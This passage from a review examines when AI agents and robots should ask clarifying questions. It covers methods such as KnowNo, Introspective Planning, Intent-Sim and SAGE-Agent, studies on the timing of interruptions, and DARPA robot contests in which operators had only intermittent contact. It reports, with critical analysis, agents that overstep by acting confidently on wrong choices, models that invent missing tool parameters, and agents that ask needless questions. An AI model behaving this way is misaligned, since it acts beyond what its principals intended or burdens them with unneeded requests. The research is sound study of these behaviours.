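Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, the robot planned correctly in 76 per cent of 50 trials and completed the task in 74 per cent. A robot that always took its top option completed the task in 38 per cent. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level, had the same planning success but required help at 72 per cent of steps.

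A second robot worked in an office kitchen, where it received commands such as "place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. It chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85 per cent, and asked for help in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for the simpler method. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, and the 11-point gap comes from failures in carrying out the plans, which KnowNo's guarantee does not cover.

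### Fewer needless questions

A robot may ask for help often but in the wrong cases, so *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) measures two kinds of error separately. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is unsure. The overstep rate is the share of wrong choices among the tasks on which the robot is sure.

The method has the model reason about the command before it assigns any probabilities. In advance, people mark the valid actions in 400 example tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why those actions are valid. When a new command arrives, the program finds the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model explains which actions fit the new command, then either names the valid actions directly or gives probabilities for conformal prediction.

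Liang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, some with safety hazards. The target for conformal prediction was 85 per cent.

| Result, in per cent | KnowNo | Introspective Planning, conformal | Introspective Planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action among the options kept | 84.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| Tasks on which the robot asked for help | 77.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
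| Over-ask rate | 51.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Overstep rate | 35.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 |

With conformal prediction, Introspective Planning nearly eliminated over-asking, but it did not clearly prevent more wrong actions than KnowNo. Its lower overstepping rate counts only tasks on which the robot did not ask. Introspective Planning went ahead without asking on 37 per cent of tasks and KnowNo on 22.5 per cent, so each made roughly eight confident mistakes per hundred tasks.

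The direct version was better on both measures, but it carries no guarantee. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to conformal prediction being more conservative. That can explain the extra needless questions, but not why the robot overstepped more, since a conservative robot should overstep less. The problem may be partly that their conformal version treats the options as mutually exclusive, so two equally acceptable actions have to split the probability. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish types of uncertainty, so a robot using it might still question the operator about the leak.

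### Comparing possible answers

Software agents face the same problem with a much larger range of possible actions. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes a method called Intent-Sim, in which a language model writes a clarifying question about the request, then generates ten replies that a user might give. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the estimate of ambiguity.

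For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the published example, 80 per cent of the simulated replies meant awards won and 20 per cent meant nominations. If all the replies agreed, their entropy would be zero and the agent would answer without asking. The method suits wording that is ambiguous only in theory, such as "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but seldom does.

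Zhang and Choi tested GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on answering questions, translating, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They aimed to find the inputs where clarification would improve the result, not those the model would get wrong even with clarification. Intent-Sim ranked the inputs best in four of the six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

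When GPT-3 could ask for clarification on 30 per cent of the questions in the question-answering test, Intent-Sim captured 49 per cent of the improvement available from asking about all of them, while random choice would capture 30 per cent. But an older method, which samples several answers and measures how much they disagree, did equally well. With the smaller Llama model, Intent-Sim captured 26 per cent, less than random choice.

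A later paper, *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), found similarly small effects when it compared strategies in conversations with a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions in place of a person. On AmbigQA, accuracy was 62.0 per cent with Intent-Sim and 63.5 per cent with no special strategy. On Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous database questions, the figures were 68.5 and 66.2 per cent.

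### Counting the gaps in a tool call

An agent that works through software tools can look for gaps in a command more concretely, because each tool has a fixed list of parameters and the agent can check which ones the command settles. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) use this list in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* to separate what the user wants from what the language model predicts.

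SAGE-Agent has a language model propose possible tool calls and mark the parameters it cannot fill in. A parameter the user has specified gets a probability of 1, one with n possible values gets 1/n, and one with unlimited possible values gets a very small fixed number. The agent multiplies these numbers to get the certainty of the whole call. If the certainty is too low, the agent looks for the question whose answer would raise it most, after a penalty for asking about the same parameter again.

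Suppose the robot's tool for closing valves needs a valve (left or right) and a speed (slow, normal or fast), and the operator has given neither. SAGE-Agent's certainty is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. Asking about the valve would raise it to 1/3, and asking about the speed would raise it to 1/2, so SAGE-Agent would ask about the speed first, although choosing the wrong valve could do far more harm. Its formula counts anything other than an exact match with the user's intention as equally bad, and doesn't account for evidence that one valve is more likely than the other.

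The system also still relies partly on the language model's own predictions. The model identifies which parameters the user has specified, so if it fills in a value the user never gave, the system may treat that value as certain.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a benchmark with a simulated user and tasks involving documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, it got 59.7 per cent of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best rival, a prompted agent that also saw the parameter lists, got 55.7 per cent right and asked 2.56 questions. On requests that already contained everything necessary, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, about half the rivals' rate. Suri and colleagues describe this as approaching the ideal of zero, but it amounts to about one unnecessary question per task.

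### Asking the model for two numbers

Methods that need many samples or access to a model's probabilities can be slow, expensive or unavailable. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried an approach that needs neither. At every step, the model states its confidence that the next action will help and, separately, its uncertainty about the request, from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 when critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if this uncertainty is 0.5 or more. A single confidence score cannot support such a rule, because it may be low either when a shop stocks many similar shirts or when the user never gave a size.

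Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. On the household tasks, F1 averaged 0.68 with two numbers and 0.39 with a single confidence figure. On the shopping tasks, it averaged 0.46 and 0.18, respectively.

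These gains are large, but they start from a very low base. An agent that asked about every request would get an F1 of 0.67, since half of its questions would be justified and it would miss no ambiguous requests. The new method barely beats that on household tasks and falls well short of it on shopping. Accuracy is a fairer test because it also counts the clear requests an agent correctly leaves alone. The method's accuracy averaged 68 per cent on household tasks but only 49 per cent on shopping, which is about the same as random guessing.

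The extra self-assessment also seemed to distract the models. Average task success across all the benchmarks was 28.6 per cent when the models gave a single confidence figure and 27.0 per cent when they gave two numbers. In the failures that Matsnev inspected, the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. All the methods were overconfident, so their confidence figures could help to rank actions but could not serve as the probabilities in a value-of-information calculation.

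### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Even a model that detects ambiguity may not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten mostly older models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. In one condition, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they responded to it, and a separate model checked whether the response included a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both conditions with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The first three columns of figures below show results without the passages.

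| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about them, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three-quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on almost none of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it also asked for clarification on 5.4 per cent of the clear questions, so whether it asked depended little on whether the question was ambiguous.

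The passages improved the models' answers, but none of the ten models asked for clarification of ambiguous questions more often when given them. Su and Cardie suggest that supporting text acts as a cue that a question is answerable. A passage may answer one reading of a question well without showing that the user meant that reading. Similarly, a manual with a full page on the left valve might make the robot more likely to close that valve, although the page is no evidence of what the operator wanted.

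The word "knowing" in the title overstates the models' ability to detect ambiguity. GPT-4o also called 62 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous, so much of its apparent skill came from a tendency to label questions that way. Without passages, each of the ten models scored between 51 and 62 per cent when its results on clear and ambiguous questions were averaged. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so poor detection is part of the problem.

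The larger problem is that models often fail to act on ambiguity they can detect, since a model that flags 75 per cent of ambiguous questions could ask about far more than 0.3 per cent. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards helpful-looking answers, but they did not test this by training a model differently. They also instructed the models to answer, which may have contributed. Still, other benchmarks that Liu and colleagues review show related failures. In one, models asked poor questions even after detecting ambiguity. In another, agents tended to make up missing details that their tools needed, and in a third, models became less likely to ask as conversations grew longer.

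Better detection alone would not fix such agents. In KnowNo, the program, not the model, decides whether to ask. It counts the remaining options and asks unless exactly one is left. Matsnev's threshold has a similar purpose, and training can try to teach the model to ask when it detects ambiguity.

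## When in the course of a task to ask

An agent that is willing to ask must also decide when. If it asks before starting, it may bother someone with a question it could have answered itself after a minute of looking around. If it asks late, it may already have done the work the wrong way. The person answering is usually busy, and some moments suit them better than others.

### Why an answer loses value

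Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost of delay into a simple model in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. Commitment, C(t), is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. The value of an answer that arrives at time t then has a ceiling:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

An agent cannot undo the actions it has committed, so a clarifying answer can improve only the work that remains. Gulati and colleagues expected the most an answer could help to fall at different speeds for different kinds of missing information. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal and the context, so answers about them should lose value quickly. Input information should lose value slowly, because it matters only to the steps that use the data and an agent can often find the right file by itself. An agent may break a constraint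 without noticing, and a rule that arrives late can conflict with work already done.

The model is only a rough guide because it counts actions regardless of what they do. Suppose the robot in the basement spends three minutes driving to the pump and four clearing debris from around the left valve. At the start, an answer about which valve to close was worth 8. Counting each minute as one action, commitment is now 4/7, so the model caps the answer's value at about 3.4. But the robot has not turned a valve yet. If the operator chooses the right-hand valve, the robot loses four minutes but still avoids wrecking the machine upstairs. With each lost minute counted as a loss of 0.5, the answer is worth 7.6, more than twice the model's maximum. Its value falls sharply only when the robot closes a valve. An agent should therefore ask before the first step that would be hard to reverse, which may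 come early or late in the job.

### Supplying the answer at set points

To measure the effect of timing alone, Gulati and colleagues disabled the agents' tool for asking questions and sent the missing detail themselves, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They used 84 incomplete versions of tasks from LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), 30 from TheAgentCompany (work in a simulated office) and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code).

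GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks. Each model tried each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs: with full instructions, with no clarification, and with the detail arriving 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through. These percentages are based on the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. MCP-Atlas tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10 per cent meant the first or second action.

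The score is pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. This is lenient, since an agent that succeeds in 40 per cent of independent attempts would score 0.78. A case in the table is one task version attempted by one model. The table excludes the constraint tasks from MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany, where even full instructions made no difference to the score.

| Benchmark and gap | Cases | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
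|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
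| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The pattern is clearest in the first row, where agents given the goal after about one action did almost as well as they did with full instructions. By 30 per cent of the way through the task, most of the benefit had gone. But the samples are small, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is from 14 to 9 cases out of 18.

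Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information, by contrast, keeps its value until about halfway through the task. The MCP-Atlas figures barely support this. The gain over no answer was 0.13 at 10 per cent and only 0.03, or about one case in 28, at 30 and 50 per cent. Goal and input information had each lost roughly three-quarters of their early gain by the 30 per cent point, though the early gain from goal information was larger.

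On SWE-Bench Pro, input information kept a fair part of its value to the midpoint of the task, but goal information stayed useful even longer. Goal information given 90 per cent of the way through still raised the score by 0.25, compared with 0.40 at the start. One reason may be that faulty code is easy to rewrite. The curve is also flatter than it should be because some of these repairs took a single action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

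The constraint results depend on the benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, agents with full instructions scored 0.12, no better than agents not given the constraint, so an answer could not be expected to help. On TheAgentCompany, no agent passed. Only SWE-Bench Pro gives a usable result. Scores there fell slowly from 0.81 to 0.68 as the answer came later, but stayed above the 0.56 scored with no answer.

The models largely agreed on TheAgentCompany, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87, and Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that the timing effects are properties of the tasks. But the correlations compare which tasks each model passed at each point, so they would be just as high if the models found the same tasks easy.

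### Whether a late answer is worse than none

The paper's table contradicts its abstract, which states that deferring any type of clarification past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Of the table's 18 results at 70 and 90 per cent, 10 are above the score for no answer (including all eight on SWE-Bench Pro), 2 equal it and 6 are below. Most of the shortfalls are tiny, and the largest, for clarification of context on MCP-Atlas, comes from a group of only five cases. Real harm is most plausible for clarification of input information on MCP-Atlas at 90 per cent, where the score fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two cases.

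A late answer can do damage. In one office task, the agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors by rescaling the finished report. But according to the body of the paper, the results do not support the idea that late constraints generally make things worse.

Late answers waste work. On TheAgentCompany, when the answer came 10 per cent of the way through the task, all of the agent's earlier actions also appeared in a fully informed run. When it came at 90 per cent, 21.7 per cent of them did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of actions missing from the informed run rose from 0.7 to 10.4 between the same two points. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent later. A software agent mostly wastes computing time, which is cheap, but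 a robot also uses battery charge.

### When agents ask unprompted

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a simulated user who could supply the missing detail. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

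| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none | not given |

Across the models, 72 per cent of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task. The sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no visible difference. Asking at that stage would be far too late if goals had to be settled in the first few actions, but the evidence for that comes from a different benchmark, MCP-Atlas.

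GPT-5.2 asked questions in only half of the sessions, although every task had something missing, so it is strange that Gulati and colleagues call it an over-clarifier. They did find that it succeeded less often than Claude, which never asked more than one question. They suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than the number, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that.

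All three models date from late 2025, so current models may behave differently. The benchmarks discussed below include newer models, but they measure whether agents ask and what they deliver, not how far into a task they first ask.

### The person on the other end

The best time for an agent to ask may be a bad time to interrupt the principal. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 16 people edit documents, summarise videos and search the web, and interrupted them with full-screen pop-ups in which they had to choose a headline for a news story. Some pop-ups came at natural breaks, such as just after a correction, and others while people were typing or watching a video. Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49 per cent higher. People also rated the well-timed interruptions as more respectful of their work. Bailey and Konstan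 (2006) suggest that this is because a person's attention is briefly free between tasks.

Timing had no significant effect on how long the work took, although the experiment measured the time to resume work only to the nearest second and could have missed small delays. In another experiment, reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered emails as a personnel manager while a supervisor interrupted them by telephone or instant message about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, they finished a batch in just over 20 minutes, compared with nearly 23 when nobody interrupted them, and made no more errors. They wrote slightly shorter emails when interrupted and reported more frustration, effort and stress, with stress at about 9 on a 20-point scale instead of 7.

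A designer who measures only the operator's output could therefore conclude that questions do no harm. The experiment lasted about an hour and a half, so Mark and colleagues could not tell whether people would adapt or wear out over longer periods. Whether the supervisor's questions concerned the work in hand made no difference to speed, so an agent should not assume that a relevant question is harmless.

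Field evidence with AI assistants points the same way. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 programmers for five working days with an assistant that offered suggestions unasked. The programmers took up 52 per cent of the offers that came just after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62 per cent of those that came after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. Offers prompted by an ambiguous request, the nearest thing here to a clarifying question, fell in between, at 46 per cent taken up. The content of the offers varied with their timing, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

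People also ignore many messages. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), another study of unsolicited programming help, users engaged with 53 per cent of 398 contacts, found 12 per cent disruptive and did not respond to 35 per cent. Ignoring a suggestion does little harm, but an agent that asks a question may sit idle until someone answers.

### Asking at once or looking first

One policy is to ask every question at the start. The principal has just given the command and presumably still has it in mind, one message can cover all the questions, and the agent has not yet committed to anything. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write new software for a client, the agent reads the client's materials, asks its questions in a separate phase and only then starts to code. This suits a new program because there is little existing code that could answer the questions.

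There is a strong case for an agent to examine whatever is available before asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks that each had several gaps. It asked about roughly 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only about 11 per cent when it had just the written task. The benchmark deliberately uses gaps that emerge during the work, so the drop would probably be smaller with ordinary commands. The drop was also smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the wording, so an agent can ask about those immediately.

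Exploring before asking can also reduce the number of questions an agent needs. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) compared models that repaired code from shortened descriptions and had to question a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked 4.0 questions on average. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and needed 6.0 to gain about the same amount of information, partly because it asked for details that were in the code. Exploring first plausibly explains the difference, although the two models also differ in other ways.

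Exploration cannot replace questions altogether. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later additions from the project, but not the rest.

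Sometimes the principal doesn't know the answer at the start either. In an example from the same paper, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment has usually gone through, so a retry would charge the customer twice. The user hasn't seen the logs, so asking questions at the outset would probably not reveal the problem. An agent that reads the logs first can avoid the double charge or ask a much better question.

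An agent can combine the two policies. If the goal is unclear, it can ask about that at once, because it won't know what to look for until the goal is settled. For other gaps, it can first take steps that would be useful under any reading of the command, then send its remaining questions together before taking a step that depends on the answers. A long list of questions is hard to answer, though, and some of them may turn out not to matter.

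When replies are slow, an agent should ask early enough to have the answer by the time it needs it. If replies take four minutes, a robot should ask which valve to turn at least four minutes before it has to turn one. It cannot ask until it knows there are two valves, so it should ask as soon as its camera shows both. If it is about to drive out of radio range, it should ask earlier still, even though the question may prove unnecessary. Robots that return at intervals to report face the same choice on every visit, because any question they leave out has to wait until the next one.

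## Robots working out of contact with their operators

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run two contests for robots with poor links to their operators. In the Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, operators could always send commands, but while the robot was indoors they could see its surroundings only for brief moments. In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, robots left radio range, and each team had to decide when its robots should return.

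### A link for commands but not for pictures

The Robotics Challenge imitated a disaster site. At the Finals, each robot had to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross a field of debris and climb some stairs. Three of the 23 teams finished all eight tasks. The four tasks between the door and the stairs took place indoors, where DARPA deliberately degraded the network.

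*Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment for degrading the network, describes two links between robot and operator. One was always on, worked in both directions and carried up to 9,600 bits per second, enough for short commands and status messages. The other carried camera images and 3D scans from the robot to the operator at 300 million bits per second. Indoors, this faster link opened for only one second at a time, though in that second it could carry as much data as the slow link could in almost nine hours. The blackouts between these openings lasted up to 30 seconds at the start of a run, grew shorter as the run went on and ended after 45 minutes. The teams did not know their timing in advance.

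These rules rewarded autonomy because pictures were scarce. Early in the run, an operator who wanted a new picture before every small movement could order only about two movements a minute, so a job with twenty movements would take about ten minutes. A robot that could turn a valve after seeing it once needed only one picture. IWL's staff, who monitored the traffic, noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and inferred that these robots were more autonomous. That is plausible, but a well-prepared team might have had both a better robot and software that used less data.

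Some teams made better use of the bursts by compressing a complete set of images and scans until it took only a third of a second to send. They sent it three times a second so that at least one copy would get through whenever the link opened. Other teams sent tiny test messages until one arrived, then used the slow link to tell the robot to transmit. The robot in the basement could similarly keep a compressed photograph of the two valves ready to send when the link next opens.

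Remote control can work well over a slow link if the connection is unbroken. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials in December 2013, DARPA reduced the link's capacity and added delays. The Japanese team SCHAFT won with 27 of 32 points, seven more than the runner-up. *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that SCHAFT relied on a very skilled operator who steered the robot in real time. Seth Teller, who co-led the MIT team, expected that advantage to shrink if DARPA cut the link at times.

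### Who decided what

Teller's own team divided the work between operator and robot differently. The operator pointed out an object, such as a valve, in the robot's camera view. The robot matched it to a template in a built-in dictionary and planned the movement itself. The valve template, for example, specified that a valve turns about a single axis. At the Trials, picking up a drill took separate commands to find it, walk to the table and grasp it. The team later combined these into one command.

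With this method, the operator marks the valve on an image, so the robot never has to work out which valve the operator means. But the operator needs a recent image, and the blackouts delayed those images.

RoboSimian, a four-limbed robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, could stop and wait for instructions whenever it ran into a problem or finished its immediate task. It kept three points of contact with the ground, so it could stop at any moment without falling over. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing even when standing still, so it risks falling while it waits.

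Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, systematically compared teams' methods and performance. Twenty of the 23 teams let them watch the operators in the control room. They broke each task into subtasks, counted attempts and critical incidents, measured times, and correlated the results with each team's methods. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities against the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors, with adjustable viewpoints.

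This finding only partly supports IWL's view that the most autonomous robots did best, since a balance can also mean leaving some decisions to the operator. It also does not prove that the methods caused the success, because the teams differed in their robots, budgets and experience as well.

Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) report in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that operator errors also made up a significant share of the mistakes in their team's first two events, and that several Robotics Challenge teams had found the same. The paper attributes these errors to pressure, too little practice in unfamiliar places, and having to control several robots from several computers.

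### When to come back and report

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins. Only one person per team, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots during a run. At the Final Event in September 2021, the robots had 60 minutes to find 40 objects. A team earned a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. The supervisor had to submit each report, so a robot that never regained contact earned nothing for the objects it had found.

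The winning team, CERBERUS, let its supervisor give each robot a time budget for exploring out of range. In the final, these budgets were 5 to 13 minutes. When the time was up, the robot went back, delivered its reports and received a new goal. The return journey roughly doubled its time away. If the supervisor set no budget, the robot backtracked as soon as it lost the link.

*An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes rules followed by the robots of CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In a test in a limestone mine, a robot retraced its path if it had been out of range for more than 10 minutes. If too much unsent data had built up, the robot headed for a place with a strong signal and resumed exploring once the backlog fell below 200 kilobytes. If the backlog had not shrunk after a minute, which might mean that the network was congested, the robot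 moved closer to the base.

A third team, MARBLE, designed its robots to continue the mission when they lost contact. But a robot returned to radio range once it had three unreported finds, or had explored for five minutes with at least one (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*).

The table shows what is lost by following each rule. The times apply if the way back is clear and takes as long as the way out.

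| Rule | What sends the robot back | Longest silence | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS, with a budget | 5 to 13 minutes of exploring | 10 to 26 minutes | Exploring time, even when the robot has found nothing to report |
| CERBERUS, without a budget | Loss of the link | Usually short | Everything beyond radio range |
| CoSTAR, time limit | 10 minutes without contact | About 20 minutes | Any promising passage the robot is following when time runs out |
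| MARBLE | Three finds, or five minutes with one | No fixed limit | News of a robot that has found nothing |

MARBLE's rule avoids pointless journeys, but it can bring a robot back too late. Suppose a robot makes its first find after travelling for 30 minutes. It explores for five more minutes and then needs up to 35 minutes to return, by which time the contest is over. A fixed time limit prevents this but makes other robots return with nothing to report.

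Fixed limits also help when a robot misreads an ambiguous command without noticing, because it then has no reason to ask for clarification. If it returns on schedule, the supervisor can spot the error after twenty minutes or so, whereas a robot that returns only when it has something to report may spend the whole mission in the wrong tunnel.

Something similar happened to MARBLE in the final, when its robots passed six objects that their software failed to recognise. Information about three of them reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice. The other three were in places where the robots had no link to the supervisor. Because the software had not recognised these objects, the robots had nothing to report, and the rule that would have brought the robots back was not triggered.

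### How well the rules worked

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied for first place with 23 points, and CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. MARBLE came third with 18 points, and CoSTAR fifth with 13. These scores are a poor measure of the teams' return rules. MARBLE's robots never reached 15 of the 40 objects because of narrow passages, slippery rock and stairs. They were also in contact over most of the area they explored, so the final hardly tested how they would manage without contact.

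Two shorter CERBERUS runs before the final came closer to a direct test. On the first day, the supervisor let a robot explore beyond radio range, and the team scored 7 points. On the second day, the team banned this, and the robots explored less new ground and scored 6. The ban evidently limited exploration, but the one-point difference is weak evidence that it lowered the score, since DARPA had rearranged the course and the team had changed some software settings.

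Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short, frequent trips worked better than long ones would have, because the supervisor could redirect the robots regularly. These trips also increased the supervisor's workload. In the final, one robot sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes because the team had set its gas alarm too low. The supervisor had to work through them while controlling the other robots, and scored no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an automated assistant that CoSTAR used to try to reduce this kind of workload. The assistant planned and scheduled tasks for a supervisor who could reach the robots only while a link existed.

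Contact helped when the supervisor had time to use it. Apart from the launches, MARBLE's supervisor took direct control of a moving robot five times during the final. Steering one robot into a narrow cave passage and another through fog led to 8 of the team's 18 points. An attempt to steer a robot down some stairs failed because the link kept dropping out.

Robots can also reduce the harm from losing contact by sharing information with each other. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 missions modelled on the contest, describes how CSIRO Data61's robots exchanged maps and divided tasks among themselves. If one robot left a side passage unexplored, any other could explore it.

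All of these rules assume that a robot can get back, so a robot due to report within twenty minutes may fail to do so if its route home is blocked. DARPA's final course included a mechanism that closed an opening behind a robot, and team CERBERUS had not designed its return-home software to handle moving obstacles. When a MARBLE robot detected a trapdoor closing, it marked the passage as blocked on its map and could plan another route.

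### Putting a limit on old news

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *iHERO*, turned the maximum reporting delay into a formal constraint:

⋃ Mᵢ(t) ⊂ Mₕ(t + Tₕ), for all t ≥ 0

Anything that any robot has mapped by time t must reach the operator by t + Tₕ, where Tₕ is the longest delay the operator will accept. Within that limit, the robots try to complete the map as quickly as possible.

The robots' radios work only at close range, so they pass on data by meeting. Each robot has two partners, which links the whole group in a ring. When two partners meet, they:

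1. merge their maps and divide the unexplored edges between them;
2. choose a time and place for their next meeting;
3. check whether a robot going straight from that meeting to the operator would still deliver everyone's data in time;
4. if not, send one of the pair to the operator before the meeting.

The robot that goes back carries news from the others as well, so they can keep exploring. This also lets them work further away. With N robots moving at speed v, each with a radio range of c, the greatest distance they can explore from the operator is at most

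(1 − 1/2ᴺ) × Tₕ × v + N × c

A robot working alone can spend only half the allowed time travelling out, because it needs the other half to return. With more robots, one can explore further while another carries information back to the operator. At 0.5 metres per second, with a two-minute limit and a radio range of 3.5 metres, one robot can reach at most 33.5 metres from the operator and four can reach about 70. Each robot after the fourth adds little more than its own radio range.

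In a simulated office of 50 by 30 metres, six robots covered 53 per cent of the area when delays were limited to 120 seconds, and all of it when the limit was 240. The longest delays were 118 and 227 seconds respectively. Under the tighter limit, the last two returns added just 2 and 4 per cent to the map, because the robots were spending most of their time travelling and meeting.

The operator can ease this trade-off by moving closer to the robots. In a simulated cave with a limit of 100 seconds, the robots covered 59 per cent of the area when the operator stayed put and all of it when the operator followed them in. This helps little when the building is too dangerous for the operator to enter.

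Robots that shared data returned to the operator less often, even when the operator stood still. With four robots and a limit of 150 seconds, iHERO covered between 70 and 92 per cent of three simulated sites, with about five returns to the operator. Robots that explored independently covered 64 to 71 per cent and needed 16 returns. In the smaller of two offices, Tian and colleagues' table shows that a method that divided the robots into subgroups covered 85 per cent, compared with iHERO's 77, although they state that the stationary version of iHERO had the highest coverage of all the comparable methods.

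In a test with four real robots, the longest delay was 102 seconds against a limit of 120, and the operator had the full map after about eight minutes. The guarantee weakens when a robot breaks down, because its partner waits for it at the meeting point and every robot's updates arrive late.

### Bringing the operator to the problem

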